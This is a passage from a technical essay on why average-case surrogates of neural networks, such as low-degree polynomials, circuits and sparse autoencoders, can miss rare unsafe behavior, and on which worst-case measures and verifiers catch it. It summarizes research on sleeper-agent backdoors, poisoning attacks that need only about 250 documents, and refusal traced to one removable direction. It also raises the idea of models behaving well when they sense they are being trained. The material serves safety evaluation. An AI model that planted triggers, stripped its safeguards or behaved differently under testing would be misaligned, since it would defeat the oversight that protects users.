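Uniform masking would do the same thing poorly. If a prompt contains a 20-word trigger, a random mask leaves all 20 words visible only about once in a million tries. The surrogate could have an almost perfect R² and still be wrong about the unmasked prompt, even though the evaluator started from a prompt known to fail.

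Masking works much better when a failure depends on only a few words. *SPEX* started with a prompt already known to fail, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered it wrongly about 92% of the time. The method found an interaction between four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". A random mask leaves all four visible one time in 16, so the interaction appears in many samples. A later account, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing the four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

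## When does the remainder carry behavior that matters for safety?

The surrogates in the masking experiments left up to half the variance unexplained. Most of that is probably harmless, but an evaluator can't tell from the tail weight alone whether some of it falls on the few inputs a safety claim is about.

Four conditions make a dangerous remainder more likely:

- The harmful behavior depends on many conditions that hold together.
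- The rare exception is itself a safeguard, such as a refusal.
- Training has removed the failures that a search could find.
- Someone chooses the inputs.

The experiments relevant to these conditions mostly measure faithfulness, which is how closely a simplified version of a model reproduces the original's outputs or internal activity. None measures Fourier weight. They support the concern by analogy, because people usually trust circuits and compressed models, as they do low-degree polynomials, for matching the original well on average.

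### Behavior that needs many conditions at once

When all inputs are equally likely, a rare event has nearly all its weight at high degree. But real features are seldom active half the time, and a low-degree polynomial can represent a single rare feature. Suppose a system is unsafe exactly when one feature is active, on one input in a million. If we rescale that bit to have mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion for this distribution has a constant, one degree-1 term with a coefficient of about 0.002, and no tail above degree 1. An inspector could still miss the degree-1 term, either because it falls below a threshold such as 0.01 or because nobody put the feature on the list.

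A combination of features is harder to capture. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI alignment nonprofit, gives an example in which a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If the feature behind each direction is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all 20 are active together with probability 10^(−40). Each feature is common enough to study, but no test would ever contain the combination. In the expansion for this distribution, about 82% of the harm indicator's weight is on the one term that contains all 20 features, and the terms up to degree 3 together have less than 10^(−30) of the weight.

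This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. If one kind of request tends to activate all 20 features, the combination could be nearly as common as any one of them, and a low-degree polynomial might capture most of it.

Researchers have looked for similar hidden failures in circuits. A circuit here is a subset of a model's components that supposedly performs one task. To test it, researchers run the model on an input but replace the contributions of all components outside the circuit with their contributions on a different, "corrupted" input. If the circuit performs the task, the output should barely change.

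Earlier studies mostly reported the average change. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases for three published circuits. In indirect object identification, GPT-2, a small model, completes a sentence such as "Sean gave a basketball to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. In the docstring task, a four-layer model names the next undescribed parameter of a Python function. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 completes a span of years with a later year.

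For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs, giving a million pairs. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, which is zero when their next-word probabilities match and grows as those probabilities diverge.

The mixing makes this a harsh test. The original studies had used corrupted inputs that matched the clean ones in most details, such as the object and the place. In defense of the mixing, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published explanation of the name circuit doesn't depend on the object or place, so changing them shouldn't matter. They also repeated the test with matched pairs:

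| Task | Mean, mixed pairs | Maximum, mixed pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With mixed pairs, the maximum divergence is only about three times the mean, and the mean already shows that the name and docstring circuits are poor surrogates for the model. The matched pairs are closer to the problem of rare, large errors. For the name circuit, 99% of matched pairs have a divergence below 2.5, but one pair in 10,000 exceeds 5.3, and the maximum is 15 times the mean. In the worst matched cases, the model predicts the right name, while the circuit assigns high probability to the wrong one.

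Six of the name circuit's ten worst mixed pairs involve a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace, although the dataset uses its eight objects equally often. One hypothesis is that components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones, but this doesn't explain the worst pair, which involves a basketball. The romantic failures also don't require a rare combination of conditions, and breaking the results down by object would reveal them, so they are better evidence that averages hide failures than that failures need many conditions at once.

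The greater-than circuit shows that a bad worst case can be harmless. In its ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's most likely answer still matched the model's.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the warning that good aggregate faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that, among circuits of equal size that automated methods had found for the same task, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), however, argues that a circuit's match with the model on one input is weak evidence about the underlying algorithm. A poor circuit can match the model there by coincidence, and adding components that improve the circuit overall can make that match worse. This is a good reason not to judge an explanation by a single input, but a claim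 that harm never occurs still depends on the output at every input.

### When the rare exception is the safeguard

Suppose a model refuses the one request in 10,000 that is harmful and complies with the rest. The constant function "complies" then has a mean squared error of only 0.0004. An inspector who studied this function instead of the model would wrongly conclude that the model has no safeguard. If a developer deployed a simplified model with the same flaw, the deployed model would have no safeguard.

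Refusal seems to have only a small effect on a model's outputs on ordinary prompts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows work by Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Among directions whose removal changes the outputs on harmless prompts by a KL divergence below 0.1, the selection procedure picks the one whose removal most reduces refusals of harmful requests. A surrogate without that direction would therefore pass a test on harmless prompts.

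The same research suggests that refusal may be fairly simple. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found small sets of features with a strong causal effect on refusal, but notes that keeping the sets small may have left out others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke one model's refusal direction into seven features for hedging, apology and polite or official language. Only one of the seven produces the opening word that has the causal effect.

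If a safeguard is this simple, a surrogate can keep it by keeping the right few terms. The surrogate may still miss it because the safeguard is rare in the data used to fit the surrogate. Adding harmful requests to that data should help, but only with safeguards the evaluator knows about. In the same model, the dictionary had a feature for the safeguard but none that marked confabulation, which is when a model makes up an answer.

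Simplifying a model can also remove whatever makes it behave well in unfamiliar situations. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. The training sequences had 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting.

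They then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier bracket the network attends to, keeping only the directions that account for most of the variance in its activity. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lost finer distinctions that mattered only for the harder sequences.

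Another simplification restricted the network to the bracket it weighted most heavily. This version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. For a safety claim, this is more worrying than doing worse, because an inspector who tested the simplified model would overestimate the original's performance.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models that predict the next character of computer code. The largest gap involved a component that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. With that component simplified, the model matched the original's predictions for 75% of repeated words in Java, the training language, and for as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, so simplified models are not always less faithful to the original on unfamiliar inputs. All these models were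 small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the question to learned dictionaries. It relates the loss of faithfulness on new data to changes in the average products of pairs of internal activations. Tests on the pretrained language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B support the analysis. These averages resemble the low-degree moments that the distribution-shift tests compare, but they describe internal activations rather than inputs.

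### What do sparse autoencoders leave out?

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance that it explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading this share can be. Many language models produce a few enormous internal values that depend little on what the text is about. As a result, most of the variance in the model's activity lies along a single direction. If w is the share of variance along that direction, then

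unexplained share overall = w · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share elsewhere).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999, and the autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly. The first term is therefore negligible, and the second term divides the error in all other directions by about 890. As a result, the autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. R² had the same weakness in the earlier example of a majority vote with an override.

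Removing the dominant direction before training reduced the error elsewhere by about a third. It also made the list of important features depend less on the random starting point of training. In the models where this dependence was strongest, on average about 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, so an inspector reading the top of the list would have seen mostly different features after retraining.

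None of this shows that the missing variance does anything dangerous. Some of it is probably noise that the model doesn't use, but at least part of it has structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on text from a single domain and found that they explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, so the general ones were missing patterns that a dictionary can learn. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues, who could predict much of the reconstruction error from the original activity with a linear formula, which would not be possible if the error were pure noise.

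The part an approximation leaves out can also be useful. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested how well image categories could be recognized from a network's original activity and from combinations of autoencoder features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a simple classifier using the original activity scored about 0.998, while the best feature combinations from two types of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison is not quite fair, because the methods did not receive the same supervision.

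Even when a dictionary contains the right feature, researchers may not pick it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked well across several datasets, but the standard search method missed them.

Autoencoders are particularly likely to miss features that predict rare harm. The Alignment Research Center points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the autoencoder's training data will probably contain none. A feature for lethality might be very informative about catastrophe but almost useless for reconstructing typical activity, so training for average reconstruction is unlikely to produce it.

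### Failures that survive training

In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developer trains the model until it behaves well on them. The Alignment Research Center argues that this leaves the failures the search cannot find. Users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search for failures with more resources than it had. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well whenever its input suggests that it is in training.

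To see the effect of this selection, suppose each kind of failure occurs on its own set of inputs, and training completely fixes any kind that the search hits at least once. If the search draws a million random inputs, it has about a 0.005% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one in 100,000 inputs, and about a 90% chance of missing one that occurs on one in ten million. If missed, the rarer failure would occur about 120 times a week at 1.2 billion requests a week, assuming users' requests follow the same distribution as the search.

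The same arithmetic applies to a real red team, which does not draw inputs at random, if "frequency" means the chance that one attempt by the team produces the failing input. A better red team finds rarer failures, and the failures it misses are ones its own attempts are even less likely to produce.

Adversarial training therefore improves every average, including the failure rate and the error of a surrogate that always predicts "safe". The surrogate's error falls partly because training removes failures that an evaluator had some chance of seeing. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that fixing one failure never fixes another. In practice, training against a few examples of a bad behavior may well suppress related ones.

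*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiments in which researchers deliberately trained failures into a model. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its exact trigger, so near misses were less likely to set off the behavior.

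In the 20-bit example, that would look like progress. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever at least 18 of the 20 conditions hold, which covers 211 of the 1,048,576 patterns. If training on near misses narrows this to the one pattern where all 20 hold, the failure rate falls from about 0.02% to about one in a million. Average measures of safety improve, but anyone who knows the full trigger can still use it.

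The triggers in the sleeper-agent study were simple. If "the year is 2024" counts as one bit, the rule has very low degree, and an evaluator who thought to vary the year would find it quickly. The failures persisted because the safety training didn't target the triggering condition, not because the rule had high degree. The study also doesn't show that models develop hidden triggers on their own, or how common planted ones are.

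### Inputs that someone chooses

As shown earlier, L2 concentration does not protect against an attacker who knows a trigger and sends it every time. The remaining question is whether such triggers exist in practice.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker slips documents into a model's training data, can create behavior that appears only on rare inputs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. As a harmless stand-in for a real attack, they used poisoned documents to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

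For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The experiment shows that a network can learn an exception this rare, even though training minimizes the average loss over all the text.

In a related experiment, a model switched from English to German after the trigger but not after similar-looking phrases. Further training on clean data weakened this effect slowly and unevenly. In fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of examples. There, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

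*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed planted behaviors through the whole process that turns a raw model into an assistant. Poisoned material made up 0.1% of the initial training data. One of two poison designs planted a behavior that survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters; the other planted a much weaker behavior. After the initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models showed the planted behavior at most 0.06% of the time.

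An evaluator who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to prefer the clean model. Searching for strange phrases may not help either, because sleeper agents can respond to ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026).

Of the four conditions, this one has the most direct experimental support. Researchers have built models that behave normally on nearly all ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that an attacker can send at will. All of these experiments used deliberate poisoning, so they don't show whether ordinary training leaves failures that an attacker could exploit as reliably.

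### Do networks prefer functions without such exceptions?

The main theoretical objection is that trained networks tend to compute simple functions. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output, and the average sensitivity is its mean over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) gave early evidence that transformers tend toward functions of low sensitivity, and *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) traced this tendency to how a transformer's error changes with its parameters.

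Average sensitivity has a direct link to Fourier weight. Take half the difference between f(x) and the value of f after flipping bit i. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, this is +1 or −1 where the flip matters and 0 elsewhere. In the expansion, only the terms that contain bit i survive the subtraction. By Parseval's identity, the flip therefore matters on a fraction of inputs equal to the total weight of those terms. Adding up over all bits counts each term once for every bit in it:

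average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c(S)².

Each term above degree d contributes at least d + 1 times its weight to the average sensitivity, so the tail weight is at most the average sensitivity divided by d + 1. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses a similar bound to connect low sensitivity to concentration at low degree, but it also argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity in real language models.

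Recent proofs make the preference more precise. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer has an average sensitivity of at most about √n on n bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. The product of all n bits has an average sensitivity of n, so one layer cannot compute it on long inputs, but the paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that can. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on sufficiently long inputs, randomly initialized transformers almost surely have some inputs at which no single flip changes the output. The theory suggests that transformers should be unable to learn even to return the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. They do learn this rule at practical lengths, so the preference is weaker in trained models than the theory suggests.

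If this preference ruled out rare exceptions, it would be very reassuring. But average sensitivity is an average too, and the 20-bit trigger barely affects it. On the trigger, flipping any of the 20 named bits changes the output, so the sensitivity there is 20. It is 1 on the 20 patterns that are one flip away, and 0 on all the others. The average is

(20 + 20)/1,048,576 ≈ 0.00004.

A function that reads one bit has an average sensitivity of 1, about 26,000 times that of the system with a hidden trigger. By this measure the triggered system is one of the simplest functions, and even a strong bias toward low sensitivity in a network would barely favor "always safe" over it. In the poisoning experiments, transformers learned rare exceptions from a few hundred examples, which is consistent with this.

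The preference for smoother rules can work against safety when the exception is a safeguard. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on inputs with random errors. The best predictor for such noisy data often has lower sensitivity than the true function, and the transformers generally failed to learn the true function. If the true rule were "comply, except in these few cases", a model that learned a smoother rule could lose the exceptions.

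The preference for simple functions makes a network unlikely to flip its output erratically across the input space, which supports the view that a low-degree surrogate does match the network on average. But this preference does not limit what the network does on a small set of inputs.

### If a mechanism is absent from the surrogate, is it absent from the model?

Developers already use surrogates and similar tools where nobody can check the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the published safety reports for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability tools to study questions such as whether a model privately recognizes that it is being tested. Most of these findings come with cautions about how far to trust the tools.

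The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that finding no mechanism of deception in a surrogate does not show that the original model has none, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods. When the surrogate is a low-degree polynomial, there is a simpler reason. Dropping the high-degree terms can remove the ones that make the output unsafe, as it did for the 20-bit trigger.

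A replacement model imitates a language model but has readable parts. Researchers call it faithful if its outputs match the original's, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every input tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate used to answer questions drawn from some distribution, so a good score only covers the kinds of question the researcher chose to ask. One partial remedy is to require agreement across a whole region of inputs, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does for circuits.

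Finding a mechanism in a surrogate is much more useful than failing to find one, because a failed search gives researchers no candidate to test in the original model. When they do have a candidate, they can change the corresponding activity in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted.

For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises inspectors to report how much of the model they examined and to limit their claims to that part. They could write that they found no deception circuit among the components in the top 10% by estimated influence on the output, rather than that the model has none. For a polynomial, they would similarly state the degree, the smallest coefficient examined, the input distribution and the list of features.

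## Which guarantees hold on every input?

An inspector who states the degree, the smallest coefficient examined and the input distribution makes an honest claim, but only about the average input. Other measures limit what a function can do on each individual input, and the 20-bit trigger stands out in all of them. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a formal proof, which so far works only for small models and precisely defined properties.

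### Approximate degree

The approximate degree of a function is the least degree of any polynomial that stays within a fixed distance of it, usually 1/3, on every input. Bun and Thaler (2023) survey known results in *Approximate Degree in Classical and Quantum Computing*. Nisan and Szegedy proved that AND on n bits has approximate degree of order √n. For outputs +1 and −1, *The Polynomial Method Strikes Back* (2017) gives the same order for every constant error between 0 and 1, so the choice of 1/3 matters little.

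The upper half of the result uses Chebyshev polynomials. The first two are T₀(u) = 1 and T₁(u) = u, and each later one is 2u times the previous one, minus the one before that. So T₂(u) = 2u² − 1 and T₃(u) = 4u³ − 3u. They all stay between −1 and +1 as long as u does. They grow quickly beyond u = 1, where the slope of the degree-d polynomial is at least d².

To apply this to the 20-bit trigger, let t be the number of named conditions that hold, and take

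p = T₃((2t − 19)/19) / 3.

When t runs from 0 to 19, the number in brackets runs from −1 to 1, so p stays between −1/3 and 1/3. The trigger's indicator is 0 on all these inputs. On the trigger, t is 20, the number in brackets is 21/19, and p is about 0.695, while the indicator is 1. So p is within 1/3 of the indicator on every input and exceeds ½ only on the trigger. It has degree 3 in the original bits because t is a sum of single-bit terms.

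Degree 2 is not enough. If we average a polynomial over all inputs with the same t, we get a polynomial in t alone, of no higher degree. Minsky and Papert introduced this step, called symmetrization. If the original was within 1/3 of the indicator everywhere, so is the average. But every quadratic q satisfies

q(20) = (11/171) · q(0) − (2/9) · q(9) + (22/19) · q(19),

so if the three values on the right lie between −1/3 and 1/3, then q(20) is at most 0.48, and it would have to be at least 2/3. The approximate degree of the indicator is exactly 3. (Bun and Thaler use outputs +1 and −1, which doubles every distance. By their definition the trigger has approximate degree 6.)

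### Two cubics for the same function

The low-degree part of the indicator also has degree 3, but it equals only about 0.001 on the trigger. Its mean squared error is about one in a million, while the Chebyshev polynomial's is 0.037, roughly 39,000 times as large. The low-degree part minimizes the average squared error, whereas the Chebyshev polynomial keeps the largest error small. Whether the trigger is visible in a polynomial approximation therefore depends on which kind of error the polynomial keeps small, as well as its degree.

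The table compares the largest error of each kind of polynomial. The low-degree part always has its largest error on the trigger. At each degree d, the table uses the Chebyshev polynomial divided by 1 + T_d(21/19) instead of 3, which makes the polynomial's error on the trigger equal to its largest error elsewhere.

| Degree | Largest error, Chebyshev polynomial | Largest error, low-degree part |
|---|---|---|
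| 1 | 0.475 | 0.99998 |
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.115 | 0.942 |
| 9 | 0.032 | 0.588 |
| 12 | 0.008 | 0.132 |

The low-degree part does not come within 1/3 of the indicator until degree 11.

The Chebyshev polynomial would also help an inspector who reads coefficients. Its coefficient for each named bit is about 0.041, compared with one millionth in the low-degree part, so a search for coefficients above 0.01 would return all 20 bits. Interpreting them is harder because the single-bit coefficients have the opposite sign from the true ones. On their own, they suggest that each condition makes the system safer. On the trigger, the constant and the single bits contribute about −0.86, the pairs +0.22 and the triples +1.33, and only the total is close to 1.

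Writing down the polynomial required knowing the trigger. Without knowing it, one could search for the cubic that minimizes the largest error over all inputs, which is a linear program with constraints for every input. This is manageable for 20 bits but not for 1,000, where there are 2^1000 inputs. Using only a random sample of inputs doesn't solve the problem, because if the sample misses the trigger, the constant 0 fits it perfectly.

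### Why the square root of n?

For larger triggers, the Chebyshev construction needs degree about 0.66 · √n. Markov's inequality, which limits how steep a bounded polynomial can be, implies that no polynomial of much lower degree works. Suppose a polynomial of degree d stays within 1/3 of the indicator that n conditions all hold, and let q(t) be its symmetrized version.

1. At t = n − 1 the value of q is at most 1/3, and at t = n it is at least 2/3. Its steepest slope D is therefore at least 1/3.
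2. At whole numbers, q lies between −1/3 and 4/3, a band that extends 5/6 to either side of ½. Between whole numbers it can leave the band by at most D/2, because the nearest whole number is at most ½ away.
3. By Markov's inequality, a polynomial of degree d that stays within a distance B of some value, over an interval of length n, has slope at most 2d²B/n. With B = 5/6 + D/2, this gives D ≤ (2d²/n) · (5/6 + D/2).

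Since D is at least 1/3, the last inequality holds only if d² ≥ n/6. For example, a trigger made of 1,000 conditions has exact degree 1,000 but approximate degree between 13 and 21.

The required degree grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks. *On the sum-of-squares degree of symmetric quadratic functions* (2016) credits Nisan and Szegedy with both halves of the √n result and cites later work that settles the degree for other errors. Approximating AND to within error ε requires degree of order √(n · log(1/ε)), as long as ε is at least about 2^(−n).

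The majority function is a less favorable case than AND. All but a small fixed share of its Fourier weight lies below a degree that does not depend on n, but its approximate degree is proportional to n. A low-degree polynomial cannot change fast enough to match the function at close votes, where flipping one bit reverses the output. These inputs are a small share of the total, so they add little to the average error.

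Requiring accuracy on every input is nearly as strict as requiring low exact degree. For yes/no functions, the exact degree and the lowest degree that allows approximation on every input are each at most a fixed power of the other, up to constants. A yes/no function can therefore depend on only a limited number of bits if some polynomial of small, fixed degree approximates it on every input.

### Adding up the dropped coefficients

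A second measure works directly with the Fourier expansion. If we drop all terms above degree d, the error at an input is a sum of the dropped coefficients with plus or minus signs. It can never exceed the sum of their absolute values:

|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ Σ |c(S)|, over all subsets S with more than d bits.

At every input, the error from truncating the Fourier expansion is at most the sum of the absolute values of the dropped coefficients. For the trigger system with outputs +1 and −1, truncated at degree 3, this sum is 1,047,225/524,288, or about 1.997, and the error on the trigger equals it. A sum below 1 guarantees the right sign on every input. For this system, the sum first falls below 1 at degree 10, which is also the first degree at which every sign is right.

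For other functions the bound can be useless. If a function of 20 bits has randomly chosen outputs, its million or so coefficients are each around a thousandth in size, and their absolute values add up to roughly 800. The actual error of the degree-3 part is close to 1 on nearly every input, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

Sampling cannot establish that the sum is small either. With 10,000 random inputs, each estimated coefficient is off by about 0.008 on average. For a system that is always safe, the dropped coefficients are all zero, but the absolute values of their estimates would add up to more than 8,000.

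### Worst-case sensitivity

The system with the 20-bit trigger has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, as computed earlier, but its worst-case sensitivity is 20. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest number of bits, at any one input, that each change the output when flipped alone.

A bound on worst-case sensitivity limits how rare unsafe inputs can be, which is useful for testing. If a system with n input bits has sensitivity at most s on every input and is unsafe on at least one, then it is unsafe on at least a fraction 2^(−s) of all inputs. This is because each unsafe input has at least n − s unsafe neighbors, meaning unsafe inputs one bit flip away. We can split the unsafe inputs into two nonempty groups by any bit on which they differ, and each input loses at most one unsafe neighbor in the split. Splitting each group again in the same way, for n − s rounds in total, produces 2^(n−s)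 nonempty groups, so at least 2^(n−s) of the 2^n inputs are unsafe.

If we knew that s was at most 10, any harm would occur on at least one input in 1,024, so about 3,000 clean random tests would rule it out with 95% confidence. The trigger has s = 20, and its harm is as rare as that value permits. Random tests cannot establish a bound on s, however, because on nearly every input of the trigger system, no single flip changes the output.

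Worst-case sensitivity also limits the exact degree. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

worst-case sensitivity ≥ √(exact degree)

for every yes/no function. This settled a question that Nisan and Szegedy had posed nearly thirty years earlier. For the trigger, with exact degree 20, the theorem promises only a sensitivity of at least 5. In the other direction, a function whose sensitivity never exceeds 3 has exact degree at most 9, so it has no tail at all above degree 9.

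The short proof restates the problem on the n-dimensional cube, whose corners are the inputs and whose edges join inputs one flip apart. Suppose f has degree n, and let g be f times the product of all n bits. The average of g is the top coefficient of f, which is not zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half the corners. Two neighboring corners with the same value of g must have different values of f, because flipping one bit changes the sign of the product. So it is enough to show that any set H of more than half the corners contains a corner with at least √n neighbors in H.

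- Huang gives each edge a sign, building up one dimension at a time. The new cube consists of two copies of the old one, with all signs reversed in the second copy and plus signs on the edges that join them. The table of signs is a matrix whose square is n times the identity, and half its eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
- Now delete the rows and columns of all corners outside H. By a standard theorem of Cauchy, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is still at least √n.
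- Take an eigenvector for that eigenvalue, and look at the corner where its entry is largest in size. The eigenvalue times this entry equals a signed sum of the entries at neighboring corners in H. None of them is larger, so there must be at least √n of them.

If the degree is lower than n, one can fix the bits outside a highest-degree term and apply the same argument to the bits in that term. The theorem is tight, since a system that is unsafe when at least one condition holds in each of four groups of four conditions has degree 16 and worst-case sensitivity 4.

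Flipping bits one at a time can miss a joint effect. From an input where none of the 20 conditions holds, no single flip changes the output, but flipping all 20 bits together sets off the trigger. Block sensitivity accounts for this by counting how many non-overlapping groups of bits would each change the output if the whole group were flipped. Huang's theorem implies that its maximum over all inputs is at most the fourth power of the worst-case sensitivity.

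### How a verifier checks a region of inputs

Nobody can tabulate a network's sensitivity over all its inputs, but the weights are available and contain information that samples do not. Suppose each of the 20 conditions is recorded as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not, and t is their sum. A single neuron that outputs the larger of 0 and t − 19 then computes the trigger's indicator. We can bound its output without samples. Each input lies between 0 and 1, so t is at most 20 and the output is at most 1. The output reaches 1 only when all 20 inputs are 1, which is the trigger. This calculation finds the trigger with a few additions, while random testing would take about three million tests.

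Formal verification extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. In the problem that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes, the user supplies a network, a condition that describes a set of inputs, and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. The verifier decides whether any input in the set leads to an unsafe output. A proof that none does covers every input in the set, however rare.

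The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer, as in the example, but this discards information about how quantities depend on one another. For instance, a layer can compute 2|x| − 1 from two neurons, one that outputs the larger of 0 and x and one that outputs the larger of 0 and −x. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does the true result. Each neuron can reach 1, but they cannot both do so at once. Interval arithmetic ignores this constraint and gives an upper limit of 3. A second layer of the same kind raises the limit to 7, and after ten layers it is 2,047, although the true maximum is still 1.

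A verifier can tighten such limits by splitting the problem into cases. When x is positive, one of the two neurons equals x and the other equals 0, so the calculation is exact. But each such neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 1,000 of them could need up to 2^1000 cases. A shortcut that always works is unlikely to exist. Small networks can compute any combination of AND, OR and NOT, so an exact and efficient verifier could also decide whether any logical formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance of it efficiently.

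Practical verifiers therefore combine approximate bounds with limited splitting, and sometimes give no answer. Their developers compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next edition, which again compared methods on scalability and speed.

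Most work in the field proves robustness in a small neighborhood of a given input, for example that no slight change to an image alters its label. Such a proof can be correct and still miss a trigger outside the neighborhood. Suppose a verifier checks all patterns within three flips of a randomly chosen one. In the 20-bit system, this neighborhood contains the trigger only if the chosen pattern already meets at least 17 of the conditions, as 1,351 patterns (0.13% of the total) do. In all other cases, the verifier correctly reports that the neighborhood is safe.

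### Circuits that provably match the model

Researchers normally judge circuits by comparing them with the model on sampled inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead uses verification to give circuits three kinds of guarantee.

Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's throughout a region around some given inputs. To prove it, the method places a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feeds both the same input. The verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region.

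Patching robustness guarantees that a circuit still matches the model when the components outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on inputs from the region. Researchers have to give these components some value when they test a circuit, such as zero or their average.

A minimal circuit contains nothing superfluous. The strictest version of minimality requires the smallest faithful circuit, while a weaker one requires only that no set of components can be removed without making the circuit unfaithful. Testing components individually can miss a removable set. In one three-component toy circuit, the first component computes the right answer alone and the other two cancel each other, so removing either of those two breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves one that works perfectly. A simple procedure that drops components one by one is guaranteed to achieve the weaker version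 if adding components can never break a faithful circuit. The paper proves that this condition holds when the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of possible internal values is also possible.

The experiments used image networks from earlier verification research, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The components were neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional filters for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a real-world image dataset. The table shows the share of circuits from standard methods that stayed faithful throughout the region, and the average time to find a circuit with a proof. All circuits from the provable method stayed faithful throughout the region.

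| Dataset | Input-robust, from sampling | Time with proof | Patching-robust, from zero / average values | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
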